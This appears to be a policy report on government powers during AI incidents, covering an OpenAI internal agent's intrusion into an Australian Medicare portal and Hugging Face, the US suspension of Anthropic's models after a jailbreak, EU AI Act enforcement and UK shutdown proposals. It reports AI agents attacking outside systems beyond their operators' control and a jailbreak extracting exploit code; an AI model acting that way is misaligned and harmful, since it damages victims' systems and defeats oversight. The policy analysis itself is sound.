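No reporting law could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because the company did not yet know there was anything to report. Emergency powers, a response fund and reserved hardware would have gone unused for the same reason. Until 11 August, only better monitoring by OpenAI or the victim could have helped.

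OpenAI could have looked for the Australian activity sooner. It found it through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that began only after the attack on Hugging Face. By 20 July, when OpenAI recognised the agents in that attack as its own, 32 of the 54 days had passed. The search took up to 22 more. A legal duty to monitor agents while they run might have removed most of the 54 days, if the monitoring worked. The Australian government is considering a duty to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. Testing models before release would have helped less, because this was an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one.

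Australia's own systems could also have caught the agent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. In 2024 the national audit office (ANAO) found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only partly effective, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). ANAO records that the agency agreed to ten recommendations. The audit criticised the agency's ability to keep services running and recover after a major breach, so it does not prove that a better-rated agency would have spotted this intrusion. The portal was an old system, and moving its data to the newer platform before June would have removed this particular target.

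A warning between governments might have saved some search time. If American officials had told their allies on 20 July that OpenAI's agents had been attacking outside systems, Australian agencies could have begun checking their own servers three weeks before OpenAI found the breach. But they would have had to search very widely, because they would not have known which systems the agents had touched.

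A reporting duty would have shortened the 30 days between discovery and notice. With a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. With a 15-day limit, notice would have been due 15 days earlier than it came. Both figures assume that the law covered an incident this small and that the clock started on 11 August. A company might argue that the clock starts only once its engineers have verified what they found. A power to demand OpenAI's logs would not have saved any time during this month, because the Australian government did not yet know there was anything to ask about.

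The government controlled most of the delay after the email arrived. Another 14 days passed before the public knew. An address that staff watch around the clock would have saved most of the first 36 hours. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the government will clarify when agencies must escalate an incident, after Services Australia took four days to investigate this one and report it to the Signals Directorate. Requiring agencies to send any notice from a frontier developer to the Directorate and the AI Safety Institute on the same day would cost almost nothing. A standing right to a technical briefing within, say, 48 hours could have brought forward the meeting of 22 September by more than a week, if officials had read the email and requested one.

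Money would not have shortened any of these periods much. A law letting Services Australia record its costs and recover them from OpenAI would have answered Stone's question about who pays. An agency that expects to recover its costs can also hire outside investigators on the first day without taking funds from other work.

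## The American suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, six days before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. By the end of that evening, no customer anywhere could use the company's two newest models. By comparison, Malaysia and Indonesia had taken more than two weeks to block Grok, and their blocks applied only within their own borders.

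The models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, are two versions of one system that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

### What Washington ordered

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. His department did not publish it, but Bloomberg did four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" to export or transfer either model to any country or "foreign person", with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report). "Foreign person"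 means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. The restriction therefore covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States.

Anthropic suspended access for all users, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

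On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied only to Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
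|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected cyber defenders |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The exact terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

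### The evidence

Anthropic says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described it as making a cyber weapon operable. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's published statements mention no such request. On the night of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that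 it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported its position, Reuters' Karen Freifeld reported. The government has given outsiders less to check. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily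 strong. If both accounts are right, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the order, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

Other parts of the story come from anonymous sources. One told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House, and said only that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

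The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The dispute doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but it makes the missing technical assessment more important, because outsiders have no other way to tell whether the order was made for safety or political reasons.

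### Export control as an emergency power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The letter binds the company at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

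The trigger is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will serve or reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither condition requires harm to have occurred, unlike SB 53's test for stolen model weights.

Lawyers dispute whether these powers reach the users of a chatbot, who send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back but never receive the model. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such use within the law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power. The department could reply that access amounts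 to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign rival can train its own model on an American model's answers, a technique called distillation. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that export rules let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some individual answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. Model weights fit the law best, but an order limited to weights would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, including people who might have been needed to repair the flaw.

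An export order can also fail to stop an incident. OpenAI's internal model entered the Australian portal while the company's own researchers were using it. A ban on foreign access would have let that test continue, as long as the staff running it were American. Fable 5 went offline in the United States only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A company with better identity checks could have kept the model running for American users.

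Anthropic had few ways to challenge the letter. It could apply for a licence, but Lutnick had set no standard for lifting the requirement, which was to last "until further notice". Kessler told Congress that such letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Spencer Fane notes that the 30 June letter, too, provides no notice, hearing or appeal if the controls return. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

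Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. By then the models had been offline for 11 days. Judicial review that slow may settle the law for future orders, but it gives little help to a hospital or security team that has just lost a tool it was using.

Emergency economic powers would not have given the suspension a firmer legal basis. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has used sanctions to restrict the supply of certain cloud services to Russia. But the act protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Treasury also has no direct equivalent of a private letter requiring one company to get a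 licence.

The government can also ask a developer to limit a model's release. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked Kessler how he would get the next developer to take part, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A request backed by that threat leaves a company little choice and produces no order for a court to review.

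### Who lost access abroad

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Foreign cyber defenders lost more than ordinary customers did, because they had been able to use Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers could. The ban covered defenders from America's international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) that the ban also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

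Users in allied countries had no warning. It is not publicly known whether Washington told any allied government beforehand, but the allies' behaviour suggests that they did not know in advance. Euronews (2026) reported that the European Commission was considering the effects on EU users after the models had gone offline. The Commission then had to negotiate with the White House instead of Anthropic. The British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump put the chance at zero, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

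Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The order's wording applied to AISI as it did to any other foreign person, so the institute would have lost access just when the safeguards it had examined were in question.

Foreign defenders did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about when its international partners could return. In practice, the company was still seeking the government's agreement, though the law no longer required it.

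### The block on foreign testing

A broader American restriction on foreign testers is much harder to establish. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* says this followed lobbying by Narayan and reversed a White House ban on British access to the newest models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes a wider ban on all testing bodies outside the United States.

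Neither account cites an American order, a starting date or a legal basis for the ban. It may have been a formal directive, a request to the companies or a continuation of the June restrictions under another name. Google had also said that it would limit Gemini to vetted cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse, so the company may have imposed part of the restriction itself. It seems reasonably clear that AISI lost access to at least some new models and regained it through a minister's lobbying. AISI had no enforceable right to access, and a smaller country with less influence in Washington might have waited longer.

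### What access agreements promise

Developers' agreements with governments vary widely. To end the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, have its technical staff work alongside official testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and allocate significant compute to government research. These commitments are close to pre-positioning, although Anthropic described them as voluntary.

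Singapore got less from its October agreement with Anthropic. The agreement covers technical exchanges on evaluating models, testing standards and incident response, but gives no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Singaporean organisations can instead apply to a programme that lets vetted users test their own security with models already on the market. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and is working to extend it to selected government agencies.

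These arrangements could help Singapore investigate an incident involving a released model, but would not let it examine an internal model like the one that entered the Australian portal. A company's home state can also prevent it from keeping its promises. Even if the October agreement had existed in June, Anthropic would have had to cut Singapore off or risk prosecution.

Researchers at the University of Surrey therefore recommend that countries negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Governments are the right party to negotiate with, but they can also break their word, and Britain's close relationship with Washington did not win it an exemption. A guarantee would be more useful if it included a licence, issued in advance to named testing bodies and emergency teams, that stayed valid during a general suspension. Lutnick's letter of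 26 June shows that the department can draft exemptions for particular partners, but it took two weeks, and Anthropic restored access only to American organisations.

### Containing a danger and disarming the responders

The order can look like a clumsy but successful act of containment. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials probably used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available, and that they weren't trying to cut off Europe. Americans lost the models too. If Fable 5 had given attackers a new capability, people in every country would have benefited from the US government's ability to withdraw it in one evening, which no host state had.

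CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, stresses instead that the order hurt cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's evidence, other models found the same flaws, and attackers could still use those models. If that evidence is right, the order took a good tool away from defenders without stopping attackers from finding the flaws.

Both interpretations can be true, since one concerns officials' intentions and the other the effects of their order. The effects matter more to a host state, because it cannot check Washington's intentions during an emergency and its engineers lose access whatever those intentions were.

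Exempting foreign responders would reduce the conflict, but it would not always be safe. Each exemption leaves another copy of the service running and another set of passwords to steal. If the danger were a model acting against its operators' wishes, a government might reasonably want every instance stopped, even those in friendly laboratories. The case for exemptions is much stronger when the danger is a jailbreak that helps users find software flaws, because defenders need the same help to find and repair flaws that attackers might exploit.

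Some foreign customers have started looking for models that the US government cannot cut off. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of export control risk, and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has urged customers to use models with public weights. During a suspension, a host state that keeps such a model on its own hardware could still use it to search its networks for flaws, but not to reproduce a failure in Anthropic's system.

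## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. About seven weeks earlier, in June, it had been negotiating with the White House over access to Anthropic's models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the main powers as demanding information, examining a model, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, including Anthropic. They are the most developed powers that a host jurisdiction holds over foreign developers.

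The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the Union. These developers must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

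The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards for high-risk AI systems were late. The powers over general-purpose models stayed the same. Most of these powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, and the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act shows no changes to those articles.

### Reporting an incident

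Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The developer must report "without undue delay", but the article sets no specific number of days. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from a similar one for high-risk AI systems.

The reporting deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote the Code, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the two shortest deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days for a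 death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. For infrastructure disruption, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies, so the Commission might have to argue with it about what counts as undue delay. To encourage early reports, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

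The duty to report can still start too late. Gomez and colleagues note that all four of the Act's categories of serious incident require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. A developer may see its model help someone design a weapon but never learn what that person did next, and so have no duty to report it. The Code goes further on cybersecurity by counting theft of a model's weights as a breach that developers must report within five days.

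If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 16 August, 25 days before it emailed Australia. But such a small intrusion probably would not have counted as serious, and any report would have gone to Brussels instead of Australia.

### From an alert to a fine

The Commission does not have to wait for the developer's report, and it can skip some of the later steps.

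| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Developer's rights | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Suspicion of a concrete risk across the Union | Scientific panel | None | None |
| Information (Article 91) | Need to assess compliance, or a justified request from the panel | Commission | Stated legal basis and purpose | Set in each request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | AI Office; Commission for access | Stated reasons; may object to the experts | Set in each request |
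| Restriction or recall (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission | Hearing, afterwards if urgent | Normally ten working days or more for the hearing |
| Fine (Article 101) | Intentional or negligent breach | Commission | Preliminary findings, access to the file, reply, court review | At least 21 days to reply |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Their alerts give the Commission a source of warning other than the developer, but the AI Office may decide not to act on an alert.

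Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether a company is complying with the Act. Officials who want logs showing which hospitals an agent has entered would therefore have to connect their request to a possible breach. That should be easy for a model with systemic risk, because its developer must reduce risks and report incidents.

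The rule on when time limits start may be a bigger obstacle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, starts them on the next working day. If the Commission demanded logs on a Friday evening and gave the company one day, that day would not begin until Monday.

Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company turn off any logging that would track what the evaluators do.

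The Commission can appoint evaluators directly from the scientific panel or from a standing list that it draws up in advance. Such a list would be a form of pre-positioning. The Commission must still request access to the model for each evaluation, so access is not pre-positioned. The developer's home state can also block access. Under the American letter of 12 June, for example, Anthropic would have needed a licence to send the weights of its newest models to Brussels.

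Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. On this wording, the Commission could remove a model from the market without evaluating it, although a court would still expect the measure to be proportionate. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding, unlike the voluntary promises Anthropic made to the US government in June.

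A developer that refuses to provide information, give access or comply with a restriction risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it does not expressly authorise the Commission to impose them. The Commission may therefore be unable to use daily penalties, which put pressure on a developer more quickly, as the Amsterdam court did in the Grok case.

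### How quickly a restriction could bind

Developers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*. Article 18 gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before a measure takes effect, so the ordinary procedure takes at least two weeks. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

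The implementing regulation also lets the Commission impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the company appears on first examination to have broken the Act. This power took effect on 10 August 2026. The regulation sets no minimum notice, so a restriction could in principle bind a developer on the day it receives the decision. It also sets no expiry date, although an expiry date is one of the safeguards that the Cato Institute wants for emergency powers.

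The need for an apparent infringement could cause problems if a model becomes dangerous even though its developer did everything the Act requires, for example because an attacker found a new way around its safeguards. Officials would then have to argue that the developer's risk assessment or security had been inadequate, perhaps before seeing any logs.

A developer could also challenge the legal basis for interim bans. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and for fines, and neither mentions interim bans. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets the procedure for doing so urgently. Until a court rules, interim bans are the Commission's fastest power but have the least certain legal basis.

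### The authorised representative

The Commission needs a contact in the EU for these requests and decisions. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule that a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there in writing before offering a model in the EU. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the developer. Developers of open-source models need no representative unless the model has systemic risk. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the EU has similar requirements in its laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices.

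The representative checks that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation, and must itself keep a copy available to the authorities for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. It also keeps the developer's contact details. Article 54 does not require the representative to hold money for fines or victims, a copy of the weights, or the means to control a server. A developer can hire an outside firm for the job, such as Prighter, whose founder, Andreas Mätzler, wrote *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

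A developer may also lose its representative in the middle of a dispute. Under Article 54, the representative must end its mandate if it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, and immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission a warning from someone who has read the developer's documents, but the Commission may lose its contact just when it needs to reach a developer that is defying an order. Authorities have more options when a developer has its own European subsidiary, as they did with X's Paris office in the Grok case.

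### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date, a Saturday, is probably that of the announcement, because Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, posted about the requests that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

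One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that the figure belongs to the second set.

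Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request under the rules for AI systems. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply, so a developer that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before the Commission could enforce the Act, so it could not have used these powers at the time. On 1 September a Commission spokesman said only that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Two weeks later, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that a spokesman had said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in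 extreme cases. The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing models.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies. No restriction, recall or fine under these powers has become public.

The AI Office has also opened more channels for warnings from people outside a company's management. A business that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the model's developer has broken the Act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Mätzler adds that there is now a tool for whistleblowers. Such a tool might have brought the takeover of the German wiki to light earlier.

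### A developer that ignores a restriction

Suppose a company outside the EU runs a model on servers in its own country, and its only presence in the Union is a representative it has hired in Lisbon. The company's AI agents break into the computers of several European ports and disrupt them. The Commission orders the company to keep the model off the EU market, and the company does not answer.

The Commission can obtain technical documents and contact details in Lisbon. It can also warn European businesses that use the model in their products. The AI Office or national authorities, depending on the product, have authority over these businesses, most of which would probably stop using the model. But Articles 91 to 93 cover the model's developer. They do not empower the Commission to order internet providers to block a service, which is how Malaysia and Indonesia cut off Grok, or to make a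 data centre switch off its machines. A member state would have to find such a power in another law.

The Commission can then begin proceedings to fine the company. It must send the company its preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days for a reply, but a case would take much longer. The EU's investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act was still open after more than ten months. If the company had a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million. Member states can enforce payment at the Commission's request, but only against assets they can reach, such as bank accounts in the EU or money that European customers owe the company. Courts elsewhere generally do not collect another government's fines.

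The company could comply fully with the order by withdrawing the model from every European customer, while its agents continued to attack the ports from abroad.

The Commission could try to order the company to stop the agents themselves, since the regulation does not limit interim measures to market bans, but it could not enforce that order on foreign servers without help from the home state.

### Market supervision and emergencies

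These powers resemble those that the EU uses to supervise the safety of ordinary products. The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where the talks are not enough. An evaluation begins with a consultation of member states, time limits carry over to the next working day, and a fine requires a finding of fault. These procedures make sense when a company has kept poor records, but they are badly suited to an emergency such as an AI agent moving through hospital networks at a weekend.

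The Act also gives the Commission no emergency budget or hardware. Contracted cyber responders come from an EU reserve set up under a different law. Article 101 does not direct fines to victims, so a port that paid for its own repairs would have to recover the cost elsewhere.

Virkkunen says that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control and that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. Her case is stronger on speed than the Commission's habits might suggest, because interim measures need neither an evaluation nor a completed investigation. Regular talks can also help in an emergency, because officials who have spent a year discussing safeguards with a developer's engineers should know whom to call, which Australia did not. But her argument is much weaker for an internal model that the company has never put on the market, like the one that entered the Medicare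 portal, because a power to withdraw a model from sale has little effect on it.

The Commission could make these powers more useful in an emergency without a new law. It could draft an interim decision for each leading developer and agree on contacts who can be reached at night. During an ordinary evaluation, it could test whether its staff can use the access the regulation provides. It would still need evidence of an apparent infringement before signing a decision, and in the first hours of an incident most of that evidence would be in the developer's logs.

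## Shutdown powers proposed in Britain and California

The European Commission can order a foreign developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but it cannot make anyone switch off a server in California. California could give its own government that power, because OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers have their headquarters there. No state law does so yet, but a state report recommended in November 2026 that the legislature create the power. The government of Britain, which also hosts these companies, had rejected a similar power two months earlier, while adding weaker ones to a cybersecurity bill.

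### Britain's refusal

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update its 2018 rules on the computer systems behind essential services. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains that the bill would extend the rules to medium and large data centres and let regulators designate "critical suppliers", which must then meet minimum security standards. Organisations would have to give a first notice of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a report within 72. In response to a cyber threat to national security, the technology secretary could direct them to take specific, proportionate measures, such as isolating a high-risk network.

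Members of both houses tried to add a power to shut down AI. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister shut down AI systems or whole data centres that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centre operators would have had to hold regular emergency exercises and install the equipment needed to obey such an order. The government would have given them as much notice as possible so they could challenge the order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, as did ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation.

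In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment covering both models and data centres. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* adds that he wanted ministers to use the power only as a last resort.

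The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety within the government, rejected the idea in September. It told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that cutting off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Members can still press their amendments, but these are unlikely to succeed without the government's support.

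Sobel introduced a separate bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities in charge. The bill would also have the government monitor and restrict the resources used to build one. This would prevent some emergencies rather than stop them once they had begun, but only for development that Britain can regulate, and Britain has no frontier developer of general-purpose models of its own.

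### Directions to suppliers' customers, and a clause on AI agents

Less than three weeks before it refused a shutdown power, the government asked Parliament for another way to take foreign technology out of service. Amendments published on 24 August would let a senior minister give a "vendor-related direction" to companies in energy, water, transport, health, data centres and digital infrastructure. The minister could order them to stop buying from a supplier, restrict their use of its products or services, or disable and remove equipment already installed (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The power is modelled on the one Britain used to force Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks.

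A minister who considered an AI developer a national security risk could use such a direction to make British hospitals and power companies stop using its model. The minister would not need the developer or its home state to cooperate. Under the amendments, the minister could issue the direction without consulting the developer or the companies affected, and could forbid the recipients from discussing it. The government would have to publish the recipients' names but not the developer's, and would report the number of directions to Parliament each year.

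Secrecy makes sense if the government suspects a supplier of spying and does not want to alert it. In an AI emergency it could do harm, because a hospital under a secret direction could not warn a clinic that used the same model. The government could publish a direction in the national interest, and in an AI emergency it usually should. A company would also need written approval before hiring an outside specialist to help it comply, which could cause delays. GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, could publish a list of specialists for ministers to consult, and should do so before anyone needs it.

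The government turned its attention to AI agents in October, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised new laws "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that he had announced no new power, timetable or duty for developers. Less than two weeks later, the government tabled a new clause for the bill.

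The clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident (Miller, *Cyber security*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models and sanction those that refuse. The powers extend abroad through the rules on critical suppliers. If a British energy company or data centre uses a foreign model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if the model's weights are public.

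Miller and Smith could both be right, because Miller describes when the government may act and Smith describes whom it may reach. Smith opposes the clause and may be reading it as broadly as possible. Neither describes a power to stop a model. The bill provides for penalties based on a company's turnover, which could be large for a frontier developer, but Britain, like the EU, would have difficulty collecting them from a company with few local assets.

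British officials may also be unable to carry out a test that the law allows. In September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had finished their own tests, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. A British order to test one of those models would have left the companies facing conflicting demands from the two governments.

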